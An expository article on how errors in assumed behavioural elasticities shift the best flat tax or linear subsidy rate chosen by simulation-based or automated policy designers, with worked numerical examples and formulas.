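# Setting simple tax and subsidy rules with wrong behavioral elasticities

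## What a simple rule, an elasticity and a simulated population are

A government that sets an income tax or a subsidy has to guess how people will react to it. After a tax increase, some people work fewer hours, some retire, and some find legal or illegal ways to report less income. A subsidy attracts extra buyers, but nobody knows beforehand how many. Governments cannot try many tax rates on a whole country to see which works best, so economists use models to look for good rates. The dominant family of models is based on one that James Mirrlees published in 1971.

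Such a model contains a simulated population of artificial taxpayers, each with some earning ability and a way of deciding how much to earn at a given tax. The designer picks the policy, and can be a person with a formula, a search algorithm or an AI system. The designer proposes a rule, the simulated people adjust to it, the model computes a score, and the designer changes the rule and tries again until the score stops rising. The score usually measures social welfare and has a value judgement built in. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks for both the designer and the workers. It scored policies in two ways, either by equality multiplied by total income or by a sum of the workers' wellbeing that gives poorer workers more weight. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the workers are language-model personas built from US census figures.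 A score taken too early measures people who are still adjusting, so the designer in that paper can change tax rates only once per simulated tax year.

All of this describes only the simulated people. A rule's promised gain is the improvement it produces in the simulator, and its delivered gain is the improvement it produces among real people. One proposed safeguard against a gap between the two is to restrict an automated designer to simple rules, such as one tax rate for everybody. It is an open question whether this limits what the designer can gain from errors in the simulator or only makes the result easier to notice.

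### Elasticity

Tax models often pack people's reactions into a single number, the elasticity of taxable income, written e. It is the percentage change in reported income when the share of an extra dollar that a person keeps after tax (the keep-share, or "net-of-tax rate") rises by one percent. With z for reported income and t for the tax rate, Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, write it as

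e = [(1 − t) / z] × [dz / d(1 − t)]

Suppose the tax rate falls from 50 to 45 percent. The keep-share then rises from 50 to 55 percent, an increase of 10 percent (5/50). With e = 0.5, reported income rises by about half that, or 5 percent, so a person who reported $40,000 now reports about $42,000. With e = 0, the person would still report $40,000.

Most empirical studies assume a particularly convenient form of this relationship, which Creedy, in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, sets out for non-specialists:

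reported income = (income with no tax) × (1 − t)^e

A simulator that uses this equation needs only a list of no-tax incomes and a value for e, so its results depend heavily on e.

The elasticity e covers more than hours of work. Saez and colleagues also count effort, career choices, the form and timing of pay, tax avoidance and evasion, since all of these change the income people report. Creedy points out that e therefore depends partly on the tax code. If a government closes a loophole, people lose one way to respond and e falls, even though their preferences about work have not changed. So an estimate from one country and tax regime may not hold in another.

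A misspecified elasticity is one whose value in the model differs from what the real population will show. The error can be common, misstating everyone's response alike, or uneven, misstating the responses of only some groups. Either kind of error can make the other harder to detect. As Saez and colleagues show, the elasticity for a whole population is an average weighted by income, so a few high earners with good accountants can raise it by more than their share of the population would suggest. A simulator that gives every taxpayer this average could get the total response right and nearly every individual response wrong.

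For a subsidy, the relevant elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price they pay falls by one percent, or in the quantity producers supply when the price they receive rises by one percent.

### The flat tax and the linear subsidy

A flat tax applies one rate to all income and pays the revenue back as an equal lump sum to everyone. *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness* (Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl, 2020) describes such a system with a rate t and a grant b, so that a person with income y pays ty − b. The designer chooses only the rate, because the budget has to balance and the revenue determines the grant. A flat tax can still redistribute a lot, since low earners get back more than they pay.

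A simulated population of three workers is enough to show how the loop works. Without a tax, they would earn $20,000, $50,000 and $130,000. All three have e = 0.5, and the designer's score is the disposable income of the poorest. Three proposals give these results.

| Tax rate | Total reported income | Grant per worker | Poorest worker's disposable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $160,000 | $19,200 | $29,440 |
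| 51% | $140,000 | $23,800 | $30,660 |
| 64% | $120,000 | $25,600 | $29,920 |

The score rises and then falls, and a finer search puts the best rate near 52 percent. (A formula gives the best rate without a search, and that rate falls as e rises.) Every figure in the last three columns depends on the assumption that e is 0.5. The loop doesn't test that assumption, and if the simulated workers had a lower e, the search would have found a higher best rate.

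The linear subsidy is the counterpart on the spending side. It pays a fixed amount per unit, or a fixed share of the price, with no tiers and no limit on volume. For example, a childcare subsidy is linear if it takes four dollars off every hour, however many hours a family uses. When the money goes to producers, each one expands until the cost of one more unit equals the payment (*Maximal Procurement under a Budget*, 2024). Real programs are often more complicated, and a designer free to choose any rule would often want them to be. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026) lets a planner choose any price schedule for a good such as housing or childcare. The best schedule can combine a free public option for some people, discounts that vary with quantity for others, and the ordinary market for the rest.

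Linear rules are therefore not optimal even when the model is right. In the setting of *Maximal Procurement under a Budget*, for any linear subsidy, a more elaborate schedule fits the same budget, gets at least as much output from every producer, and gets more from some. People who want simple rules need a reason to accept the lost output.

### Rule classes, and why people want small ones

The rule class is the set of rules the designer may choose from. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) treat this class as fixed in advance by the practitioner, possibly for non-statistical reasons such as a budget, a fairness requirement, or the need for a decision tree short enough for an emergency medic to follow in the field.

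Classes of rules differ greatly in size. If tax rates move in steps of five points from 0 to 100 percent, there are 21 possible flat taxes. The planner in *The AI Economist* sets rates in the same steps for each of seven income brackets, which makes 21^7 possible schedules, or about 1.8 billion. These include all 21 flat taxes, since a flat tax is a schedule with seven equal rates. A thorough search of the larger class will therefore score at least as high in the simulator as a search of the smaller one, so restricting a designer to flat taxes cannot raise the promised gain. Any benefit of the restriction has to appear in the delivered gain, or in what people outside the process can see and do.

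Much of the case for simple rules is that people can understand and check them. An employee can state any of the targeting rules in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) in full to a customer in one sentence. A flat tax is also easy to state, so voters can argue about a single rate and an auditor can recompute anyone's bill on paper. A schedule learned by a neural network is harder to defend in public even when it scores well, and Zheng and colleagues themselves list simplicity and explainability among the conditions for real-world use. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), which simulates an online platform that sets its own fees, calls for interpretable AI policies, citing transparency and fairness. But a readable rule can still come from an unchecked simulator, and the paper puts calibrating the simulator with data from existing markets ahead of interpretability.

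The other reason to prefer a simple rule is statistical. The designer can fit each parameter in a rule to a quirk of the simulator, so a rule with one parameter allows this only once.

By itself, a rule class restricts the form of a rule but not its value. A flat tax of 95 percent is as simple as a flat tax of 25 percent. A parameter cap limits the value, for example by ruling out any rate above 50 percent. A designer may face either restriction without the other.

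### Exploitation without intent

Exploitation here means that a designer gains in the simulator from something the simulator has wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this precisely for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. For example, the simulator might rank a 60 percent tax rate above a 45 percent rate when the 45 percent rate would do better in the real population. Simple rules give the designer a smaller set of policies, which contains fewer pairs that could be ranked wrongly. The definition comes from work on abstract decision problems, but according to the paper it applies in principle wherever someone optimizes against an imperfect model. The paper describes the Lucas critique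 as a related idea. This is the warning in macroeconomics that policies fitted to an estimated model can fail once people adapt to them.

The designer in the three-worker example needs no motive to exploit an error in the simulation. It compares scores and keeps the highest. If the simulated workers respond too little to tax, high rates score too well and the search ends up at a high rate. If they respond too much, it ends up at a low one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same point about learned simulators in general: a strong optimizer finds small inaccuracies because that is where artificially high scores are. Good average accuracy is weak protection because, as the paper observes, a model can be right 99 percent of the time and still fail on the one step that a policy can learn to repeat.

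A designer might instead knowingly pick a convenient simulator. For example, an official who wants a high tax rate might choose the lowest respectable published estimate of e and then optimize honestly. Zheng and colleagues warn that unrepresentative simulations, whether used "out of ignorance or malice", could produce biased recommendations. The resulting tax rate might be the same in either case. But the official made the decisive choice before the search began, so restricting the form of the rule would not affect it.

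### Two answers

One argument for simple rules is that fewer parameters leave less room to profit from model error. Suppose a simulator badly understates how people earning between $90,000 and $100,000 respond to tax, and gets everybody else right. A designer who can choose any brackets can put a very high rate on that band alone and get a large simulated gain. A designer limited to a flat tax has to apply the same rate to everyone, and the accurately simulated responses of the other taxpayers lower the score. There is also a selection effect, because the best of 1.8 billion schedules is more likely than the best of 21 to rank first because of an error in its favor.

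Statistical theory gives this answer some support. Athey and Wager study rules that decide who should receive a treatment, such as a place on a job-training program, when the designer learns the rule from data. They derive an upper bound on how much worse the learned rule performs than the best rule in the class being considered. The bound is proportional to √(VC/n), where n is the number of people in the data and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many different ways the class can divide people up. With the same data, a class with four times the VC dimension has twice the bound.

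The opposing view is that a rule with one parameter can still exploit a model's error if that parameter acts on the quantity the model has wrong. A flat tax rate affects simulated income only through e, so if e is too low for everybody, a flat rate can exploit the error without a special bracket. More data of the kind that shrinks Athey and Wager's bound would not correct a wrong value that somebody typed into the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a small example in which policies differ in only one number. For one pair of models, raising that number improves the outcome in both, so both models rank the policies the same way. For another pair, raising it improves the outcome in one model and worsens it in the other across the whole range. On this view, simplicity helps only the reviewer, who can see a 70 percent rate and ask where it came from.

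The two sides are partly talking about different errors. The first is concerned with uneven errors, which a detailed rule can single out, while the second is concerned with a shared error, which a detailed rule does not necessarily single out. They also disagree about how worrying a shared error is. A defender of simple rules can reply that one shared number is the easiest part of a simulator to check, and that economists have spent decades measuring this one. But Lockwood and colleagues note that its long-run value remains elusive despite this work, and a tax meant to last depends on the long-run value.

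## Theory: how a wrong elasticity moves a single tax or subsidy rate

In the three-worker example, a search found the best flat rate by trying one rate after another. A formula gives that rate directly and also shows how far it moves when the elasticity is wrong. The formula comes from considering the effect of a tiny increase in an existing rate. If the increase would do more good than harm, the rate is too low, and at the best rate the good and the harm are equal. *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez 2000) applies the same reasoning to tax schedules of any shape, of which the flat tax is the easiest case.

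### Deriving the best flat rate

Besides e, the formula needs a number for the designer's values. Take the three workers again, who would earn $20,000, $50,000 and $130,000 without a tax. Suppose the designer decides that an extra dollar is worth 1.8 in the hands of the poorest, 0.9 in the hands of the middle worker and 0.3 in the hands of the richest. These weights average one, so a dollar shared equally among the workers counts as exactly one dollar of social gain. A flat tax takes money in proportion to income, however, and the three earn 10, 25 and 65 percent of the total. To the designer, a dollar collected from them therefore costs

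0.10 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.60

This is the average welfare weight, ḡ. A designer sees no gain from redistributing money if ḡ = 1. With ḡ = 0, the designer ignores taxpayers' losses and cares only about raising revenue to fund the grant.

Lockwood and colleagues divide the consequences of raising the tax rate t by a small amount dt into a mechanical effect and a behavioral effect. Z stands for average income.

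The mechanical effect is the change in welfare that would occur if nobody reacted. The government collects an extra Z × dt per person and returns it in equal shares, which the designer values at Z × dt. Taxpayers lose the same amount, but the designer values their loss at only ḡ × Z × dt, so the net gain is (1 − ḡ) × Z × dt.

The behavioral effect comes from people earning less. Their keep-share, 1 − t, falls by dt, a proportional fall of dt/(1 − t), so their income falls by e × Z × dt/(1 − t). The government loses the share t that it had been collecting on that income. The people who cut back lose pay but also save effort. They were already earning the amount that suited them best, so the last dollar was barely worth the effort, and giving it up leaves them almost no worse off. Because of this result, called the envelope theorem, the behavioral effect includes only the lost revenue.

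At the best rate the two effects cancel:

(1 − ḡ) = e × t/(1 − t)

Rearranging gives the formula in its two usual forms:

t/(1 − t) = (1 − ḡ)/e

t = (1 − ḡ)/(1 − ḡ + e)

When only revenue counts, ḡ is zero and the best rate is 1/(1 + e).

Suppose average income is $40,000 at a tax rate of 40 percent, with e = 0.5 and ḡ = 0.6. Raising the rate by one percentage point collects $400 per person before anyone reacts. The designer counts the taxpayers' loss as $240, which leaves a mechanical gain of $160. Taxpayers now keep 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a drop of 1.7 percent, so income falls by about 0.8 percent, or $333. At a 40 percent tax, the government loses $133 in revenue. This is slightly less than the $160 gain, so the increase is worth making. If the rate were already 50 percent and average income still $40,000, the same increase would lose $200 in revenue, which is more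 than the gain. The gain and the lost revenue are equal at a rate of about 44 percent.

At a 40 percent rate, the one-point increase still has a mechanical gain of $160, but a designer who believes that e is 0.1 expects to lose only $27 in revenue. Further increases look worthwhile to this designer until the rate reaches 80 percent.

The table gives the best rate for three degrees of concern about inequality. The first column uses ḡ = 0.75, which puts all the weight on the middle worker, who earns 75 percent of the average. The best rate under this weighting would also win a vote among the three workers, because the middle worker's favorite rate lies between the other two workers' favorites. The middle column uses the designer's weights from above.

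| Elasticity e | Best rate, ḡ = 0.75 | Best rate, ḡ = 0.6 | Best rate, revenue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 25% |

Halving e doubles t/(1 − t), the ratio of what the government takes from an extra dollar to what the earner keeps. The rate therefore changes fastest where e is small. In the middle column, lowering e from 0.25 to 0.1 adds 18 points to the rate, while raising e from 1 to 3 subtracts only 17. As e approaches zero, the best rate approaches 100 percent for any designer who cares at all about redistribution.

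For a designer who cares only about the poorest worker, ḡ is 0.3 and the formula gives 58 percent, while the earlier search gave about 52 percent. Both results are correct, but for different objectives. The search maximized only the poorest worker's disposable income, whereas the formula also includes the effort she saves when she earns less.

Early research on optimal taxation shows how much the best rate can depend on the choice of elasticity. Mirrlees calculated in 1971 that the typical taxpayer should face a marginal rate of about 20 percent, and he admitted that he had expected the analysis to support high taxes. Stern, in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (1976), traced much of this low rate to how Mirrlees had described workers' preferences, which implied an elasticity of substitution between leisure and goods of exactly one. This elasticity, which Stern writes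 as ε, measures how readily people trade free time for goods when their hourly pay changes. It differs from e but affects the best rate in a similar way. From published estimates of how hours of work respond to wages, Stern calculated that ε was closer to 0.4. In his preferred version of the model, that gives a best flat rate of 54 percent, compared with 35 percent for an ε just below one and 79 percent for an ε of 0.1.

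Stern concluded that an argument for rates above 70 percent has to rest on a very low elasticity, below perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, and not on extreme egalitarian values. His own results contradict this if the designer cares only about the worst-off person, since the best rate is then about 80 percent even with an ε of 0.5. But his claim holds for the less extreme values he considered when public spending is modest. In those cases, a very high rate from an automated designer can look like the product of strong views about inequality when most of it comes from an assumption about behavior.

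### An 80 percent tax from one wrong number

Suppose the real population has e = 0.5 and somebody has entered 0.1 in the simulator. The designer is confined to a flat tax and has ḡ = 0.6. Measure everything as a share of average income without a tax, which is $66,667 for the three workers. Then

income = (1 − t)^e

welfare = ḡ × (1 − t)^(1+e)/(1 + e) + t × (1 − t)^e

The first term of the welfare equation is the value of what workers keep, minus the cost of their effort. It equals ḡ times the area under the income curve between the current tax rate and 100 percent. The second term is the grant, which equals the tax rate times income. So the wrong e enters the score twice, through the estimate of how much workers value their earnings and through the revenue.

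The designer maximizes simulated welfare and sets the rate at 80 percent, which is the formula's result for e = 0.1. The real population then responds differently from the simulated one.

| Outcome | Simulator (e = 0.1) | Real population (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Income at an 80% tax, as a share of the untaxed level | 85% | 45% |
| Grant per worker at an 80% tax | $45,400 | $23,900 |
| Welfare with no tax | 0.545 | 0.400 |
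| Welfare at an 80% tax | 0.774 | 0.394 |
| Gain from the tax | +0.23 | −0.006 |

The simulator predicts a welfare gain of 0.23, but the actual gain is slightly below zero, so the real population would have been better off with no tax and no grant. The right rate of 44 percent would have raised real welfare by 0.097, to 0.497. The predicted gain is therefore more than twice the largest gain any flat tax could have achieved. Compared with the right rate, the mistake costs the equivalent of about $6,900 per worker.

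Much of the damage comes from setting the tax above the rate that raises the most revenue, which is 67 percent when e is 0.5. A 44 percent tax funds a grant of $22,100. Raising the rate to 80 percent adds only about $1,800 to the grant, because the workers earn so much less. Even the poorest worker, whom the designer most wants to help, is worse off. She has $25,600 to spend under the 80 percent tax, compared with $30,400 under the 44 percent tax, and the effort she saves is not worth the $4,800 difference. The other two workers lose more than she does.

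Restricting the designer to a single rate did nothing to prevent this, but capping that rate at 50 percent would have limited the loss to 0.002.

A designer who could try tax rates on the real population would soon see that income had fallen to 45 percent of its untaxed level. In *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare*, Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2025) study an algorithm that must learn how people respond in this way, by setting policies and observing the results. They measure its performance by regret, the total welfare it loses compared with the best fixed policy. If people's responses can change arbitrarily from round to round, even the best possible algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. In the standard version of the problem, where an algorithm repeatedly picks from a few options and sees how well each choice did, regret grows only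 as T^(1/2). Halving the average loss per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds for the tax algorithm, compared with about four times as many for the standard one.

Taxes are harder because the algorithm has data on what people earn but not on how well off they are. As Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain, it has to infer wellbeing from the area under the response curve, and it can learn the curve's shape only by trying various tax rates, including some bad ones. If responses follow a stable pattern and welfare has a suitably regular single peak, the algorithm can still learn at the faster T^(1/2) rate. Learning at either speed would take a long time for a government that changes its tax rate once a year.

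The example also assumes that e and ḡ are the same at every tax rate, but both can change. If a designer values a dollar less as a person's disposable income rises, ḡ goes up with the tax rate, because a high tax brings disposable incomes closer together and leaves less reason to redistribute further. This moderates extreme rates somewhat. A changing e could make them more or less extreme. Lockwood and colleagues quote a warning from Saez, Slemrod and Giertz that an estimate made near the current tax system "may not apply to a hypothetical large tax change". A government with a 35 percent tax can use a local estimate of e to judge whether 37 percent would be better, but to justify a jump to 80 percent, it has to assume that people will respond in the same way far outside the observed range.

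An accurately measured elasticity can also be the wrong one for the formula. Suppose e is 0.5, and half of this comes from people moving income into an untaxed form, such as fringe benefits. If the government leaves this loophole open, the revenue-maximizing rate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. If it can close the loophole at no cost, the elasticity falls to 0.25 and the rate rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. The government will therefore tax too little if it closes the loophole but still uses 0.5, and too much if it uses 0.25 while the loophole is open.

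### Small errors, large errors and their direction

Most errors in e are smaller than the one in the example. The next table keeps the true e at 0.5 and ḡ at 0.6 and varies the designer's belief about e.

| Assumed e | Rate the designer sets | Real welfare | Loss compared with the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.394 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.477 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.495 | 0.002 |
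| 0.5 | 44% | 0.497 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.496 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.483 | 0.014 |
| 2.5 | 14% | 0.448 | 0.049 |

A designer who takes e to be 0.4 sets a rate almost six points too high and loses 0.002, about 2 percent of what the best flat tax would have gained. The loss is small because the mechanical and behavioral effects cancel at the best rate, so a small step to either side changes very little. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best rate. With an assumed e of 0.25, the rate is about three times as far from the best one as with 0.4, and the loss is about ten times as large. A simple rule can therefore do well even if the estimate of e is only roughly right and the simulator is imperfect.

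Understating e also causes a larger loss than overstating it by the same factor. Understating it by a factor of five causes a loss of 0.103, while overstating it by a factor of five causes a loss of 0.049, about half as much. The gap is narrower for smaller errors. Assuming half the true value causes a loss of 0.020, and assuming double causes a loss of 0.014.

The extreme cases show why. As the assumed e rises without limit, the tax rate and the grant fall toward zero, and the loss approaches 0.097, which is all that redistribution could have gained. As the assumed e falls toward zero, the tax rate rises toward 100 percent, people stop earning, and the whole 0.497 is lost. In this example, overstating e never leaves people worse off than they would be with no tax, but understating it does once the assumed e drops below about 0.11.

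Stern found the same pattern in a richer model, in which the grant itself affects how much people work and the tax must also fund some public spending. He reported welfare as the amount of consumption that would be equally good if everybody received it and nobody worked. With ε at 0.5, the best flat tax is 49 percent, which gives welfare of 0.158. The lowest tax that covers public spending is 19 percent, which gives 0.153. A tax of 80 percent is about as far from the best rate but gives 0.145, a loss about two and a half times as large.

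Stern's results also provide a second version of the 80 percent example. A designer who believes that ε is 0.1 would choose a rate of 79 percent. If ε is really 0.5, the population would be better off with the 19 percent tax that funds public spending but no grant. Overestimating ε does less harm. A designer who believes that ε is almost 1 would set a rate of 35 percent, and at rates between 30 and 40 percent the loss is less than a fifth of the loss at 80 percent.

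Stern noticed that a tax set too high does more harm than one set too low by the same number of points. He also noticed that underestimating ε moves the rate further than overestimating it by the same amount. Around his preferred value of 0.4, lowering ε by 0.2 adds 14 points to the best rate, while raising it by 0.2 subtracts 9. He suggested that somebody unsure of ε might therefore choose a rate a little below what their central estimate implies.

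These results apply to a government that taxes in order to redistribute, and the direction of the error reverses for one that has to raise a fixed sum. Suppose it needs revenue equal to 20 percent of what people would earn with no tax. If e is 0.1, a tax of 20.5 percent is enough. If e is 0.5, the tax has to be 22.8 percent, because people earn less and the government needs a larger share of what remains. A designer who assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.5 therefore sets the rate too low and collects about 9 percent less than planned. In Stern's calculations for a designer with little interest in equality and a lot of public spending to cover, the best rate likewise rises with ε over much of the range. Whether an elasticity error makes a tax too high or too low therefore depends on the designer's goal.

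### Subsidies with an uptake target

Subsidy programs often begin with a target, such as getting half as many people again to insulate their homes. Let E be the price elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the subsidy covers a share s of the price, and E is the same at every price, then

uptake relative to the start = (1 − s)^(−E)

To raise uptake by half, the designer sets this equal to 1.5 and solves for s:

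s = 1 − 1.5^(−1/E)

| Price elasticity E | Subsidy share needed to raise uptake by half |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 18% |

Suppose homeowners in a region buy 10,000 insulation jobs a year at $2,000 each, and installers can take on more work without raising their prices. The designer believes E is 0.25 and offers to pay 80 percent of the bill, about $1,600 per job. The designer plans to subsidize 15,000 jobs for $24 million.

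If E is really 1, buyers order about 50,600 jobs after the 80 percent price cut, five times the starting number. The subsidy costs $81 million, 3.4 times the budget. With the correct elasticity, the designer would have offered a 33 percent subsidy and reached the target for $10 million. In practice the program would probably run out of installers or money before it reached 50,600 jobs, but the linear subsidy rule itself doesn't limit volume.

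The reverse mistake is less severe. If the designer assumes an E of 1 and it is really 0.25, the program offers a 33 percent subsidy and uptake rises by 11 percent instead of the planned 50. The program spends only $7.4 million of its $10 million budget. The government can raise the subsidy the next year, which is much easier than finding an unplanned $57 million.

As with the flat tax, understating the response makes the rate far too high. But small errors matter more in the subsidy example than in the tax example, because the designer is trying to hit a target rather than maximize welfare. If the true E is 0.3 instead of 0.25, the 80 percent subsidy costs about 8 percent more than planned.

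A target also doesn't account for whether the extra insulation jobs are worth having. If E had been 0.25, as the designer assumed, the program would have paid $24 million for 5,000 additional jobs, or about $4,800 for each extra $2,000 job. Most of the money would have gone to people who would have insulated their homes anyway. A designer who compares costs with benefits would ask what the insulation is worth to everyone else before choosing the subsidy.

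### When the elasticity drops out of the formula

Suppose each insulation job costs $2,000 and brings $1,000 of benefit to people other than the buyer, perhaps through cleaner air, however many jobs are done. Suppose also that the government can raise money without any cost beyond the money itself. With a $600 subsidy, buyers pay $1,400, so the last buyer values the job at $1,400. Adding the $1,000 benefit to others and subtracting the $2,000 cost, one more job yields a net gain of $400. The gain shrinks as the subsidy rises and disappears at a subsidy of $1,000.

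The best subsidy is therefore $1,000, equal to the external benefit, whatever E is. The elasticity affects how many people take up the offer, but not the point at which one more job stops being worthwhile. The same argument applies to a pollution tax equal to a constant amount of damage per ton. A designer with a badly wrong E would still set the correct rate and get only the forecast wrong. At $1,000 per job, the program would cost $14 million if E is 0.5 and $40 million if E is 2.

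The result depends on each additional job doing the same amount of good. If the benefit per job falls as jobs are added, the designer needs to know how many jobs there will be, so the elasticity matters again.

It also matters when public money has an extra cost. Governments raise money mostly through taxes that discourage work or other useful activity, so a dollar of spending can cost society more than a dollar. Write λ for the extra cost per dollar, p for the price and b for the benefit to others. A slightly larger subsidy brings in some new buyers, but the government also has to pay more to everyone who was already buying. Balancing the two gives

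best subsidy per unit = (E × b − λ × p)/(E × (1 + λ) − λ)

as long as E × b is greater than λ × p. If it is smaller, a subsidy of this kind isn't worth starting. With λ = 0 the formula gives b, as before.

In the insulation example, with λ = 0.2, the best subsidy is zero if E is 0.25, $250 if E is 0.5, $600 if E is 1 and $727 if E is 2. It rises with E because more responsive buyers give the government more new insulation jobs for each dollar it pays to existing customers. Overstating the elasticity therefore makes the subsidy too large, the reverse of its effect under the uptake target.

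Suppose the simulator uses an E of 2 but the true value is 0.5. The designer sets the subsidy at $727 and expects a net social gain of $4.6 million. The program instead produces a net loss of about $310,000, because it attracts few new buyers and the government spends heavily on existing ones. The correct subsidy of $250 would have gained about $70,000, which is so little that a cautious official might reasonably decide not to pursue it. With the opposite error, an assumed E of 0.5 and a true E of 2, the program still gains $2 million, although the best subsidy would have gained $4.6 million.

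However large the designer imagines E to be, the formula never gives an insulation subsidy above b/(1 + λ), which is $833 here. A designer who wanted to push the subsidy above this limit would need a different error, such as an inflated figure for b. The flat tax has no comparable limit below 100 percent.

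## Theory: which model errors a restriction to simple rules keeps out

If a designer can use seven-bracket schedules as well as flat taxes, the gain the simulator predicts for the chosen rule cannot fall, but the actual gain may rise or fall. Some of the added schedules would suit real people better than any flat tax, while others score well only because of errors in the simulator. The harm from allowing more schedules depends on whether those errors are random, affect one group, or affect everybody.

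### Random errors

Suppose the simulator's score for each tax contains a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and all the taxes on offer are equally good. The designer picks the tax with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. With three taxes, the winning score is too high by 0.85 points on average. With 21 taxes it is too high by 1.9 points, and with 1.8 billion by about 6.2. The last figure is an overestimate because it assumes independent errors, and two schedules that differ by five points in one bracket share most of their errors. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

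A smaller class of rules reduces this kind of disappointment, which is usually why statisticians recommend simple rules. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) warns that a designer who can pick any subset of people for treatment will overfit, producing a rule that follows accidents in the sample. The paper allows more complex classes as data accumulate, as long as the VC dimension, a measure of the class's complexity, stays below n^β, where n is the number of people in the data and β is less than one half. With 10,000 people, that limit is below 100.

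Random error in the score may matter less for simulated taxes than for medical trials, since a designer can rerun a simulator until the noise nearly disappears. Rerunning doesn't reduce errors in the simulator's data and assumptions, because every run repeats them.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), whose application is the risk scores that courts use before trial, has a bound that separates these two problems. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by no more than

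2C × (average uncertainty about outcomes) + (C/√n) × (4c√v + 14√log(1/δ))

Here C is the largest payoff at stake, v is the VC dimension, c is a constant and δ is the small probability allowed for an unrepresentative sample. The average uncertainty is the width of the range of outcomes that the model allows for each person, averaged across people. Restricting the class lowers v, which shrinks the part of the bound that comes from sampling. The part that comes from uncertainty about the model doesn't contain v, so simplifying the rules doesn't change it. The bound also requires the true outcomes to lie within the model's range. If the model uses a single value for e, that range has no width, and if the value is wrong, the bound offers no guarantee.

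According to the reinforcement learning paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, restricting the set of policies doesn't prevent exploitation if the set still contains an open subset, which roughly means that the designer can adjust every setting of some policy a little in every direction. If two models each rank some policies in such a set above others, and their rankings differ, they will rank at least one pair in opposite orders. This holds even if the designer keeps only the policies that score close to the best.

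Finite sets, such as the 21 flat taxes, are less clear. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studied the related case in which the designer models the world correctly but has the goal slightly wrong. It found that for any finite set of policies, some imperfect goal never reverses a ranking. (A later correction excludes some degenerate sets.) *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the matching guarantee for imperfect models. So a short list of policies may or may not be safe.

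The list of flat taxes is not safe when the simulated e is 0.1 and the true e is 0.5. As the tax rises from 45 to 80 percent, simulated welfare rises with every step while real welfare falls. Eight of the 21 taxes are in that range, and the simulator ranks all 28 pairs of them in the wrong order.

The paper's guarantee comes from the model's accuracy. Suppose a policy earns between zero and one point per step, and let δ now be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. If the designer plans about 10 steps ahead, the two models can differ on a pair of policies by at most roughly 100δ points. The limit is about 10,000δ for 100 steps. This holds for sets of policies of any size.

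### An error about one group and an error about everybody

Suppose a country has two groups of workers, employees and the self-employed, with the same total income before tax. The true e is 0.5 for everyone, and ḡ is 0.6 within each group. Overall welfare is the average of the two groups' welfare, measured as in the earlier tables, where the best flat tax gives 0.497. The designer sets either one rate for the whole country or a separate rate for each group.

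If the simulator sets e to 0.1 for both groups, the restriction to one rate makes no difference. The flat-rate formula gives 80 percent, and a designer who can set two rates sets both at 80 percent because the groups are identical in the simulator. The loss is 0.103 in either case.

Now suppose the simulator has the correct e for employees but gives the self-employed an e of 0.1, because it leaves out most of the ways they can report less income. A designer who can set a separate rate for each group taxes the self-employed at 80 percent and employees at 44 percent. The self-employed lose 0.103 and employees lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.052.

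A designer with one rate has to set an imaginary gain among the self-employed against a correctly simulated loss among employees. The two balance when

(1 − t)^0.1 × [0.4 − 0.1 × t/(1 − t)] + (1 − t)^0.5 × [0.4 − 0.5 × t/(1 − t)] = 0

Each half of this equation is one group's mechanical effect minus its behavioral effect, as calculated in the simulator. The solution is a rate of about 60 percent. In the real population, this rate causes a loss of 0.017, a third of the loss from separate rates.

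The next table shows the gains over having no tax. Moving from the flat tax to separate rates raises the predicted gain but lowers the actual gain.

| Rule | Rates | Promised gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax | 60% | 0.141 | 0.080 |
| Separate rates | 80% and 44% | 0.163 | 0.045 |

The protection that simple rules give against model errors depends on how many people the simulator models correctly. To show this, we vary the misjudged group's share of untaxed income and keep everything else the same.

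| Share of income in the misjudged group | Flat rate | Loss from the flat tax | Loss from separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 51% | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.050 | 0.078 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.103 | 0.103 |

The flat tax cuts the loss by a factor of about 25 when the misjudged group earns a tenth of income, but by only about a third when it earns three quarters. If the error is common to all groups, there is no correctly judged group to bring the rate back down.

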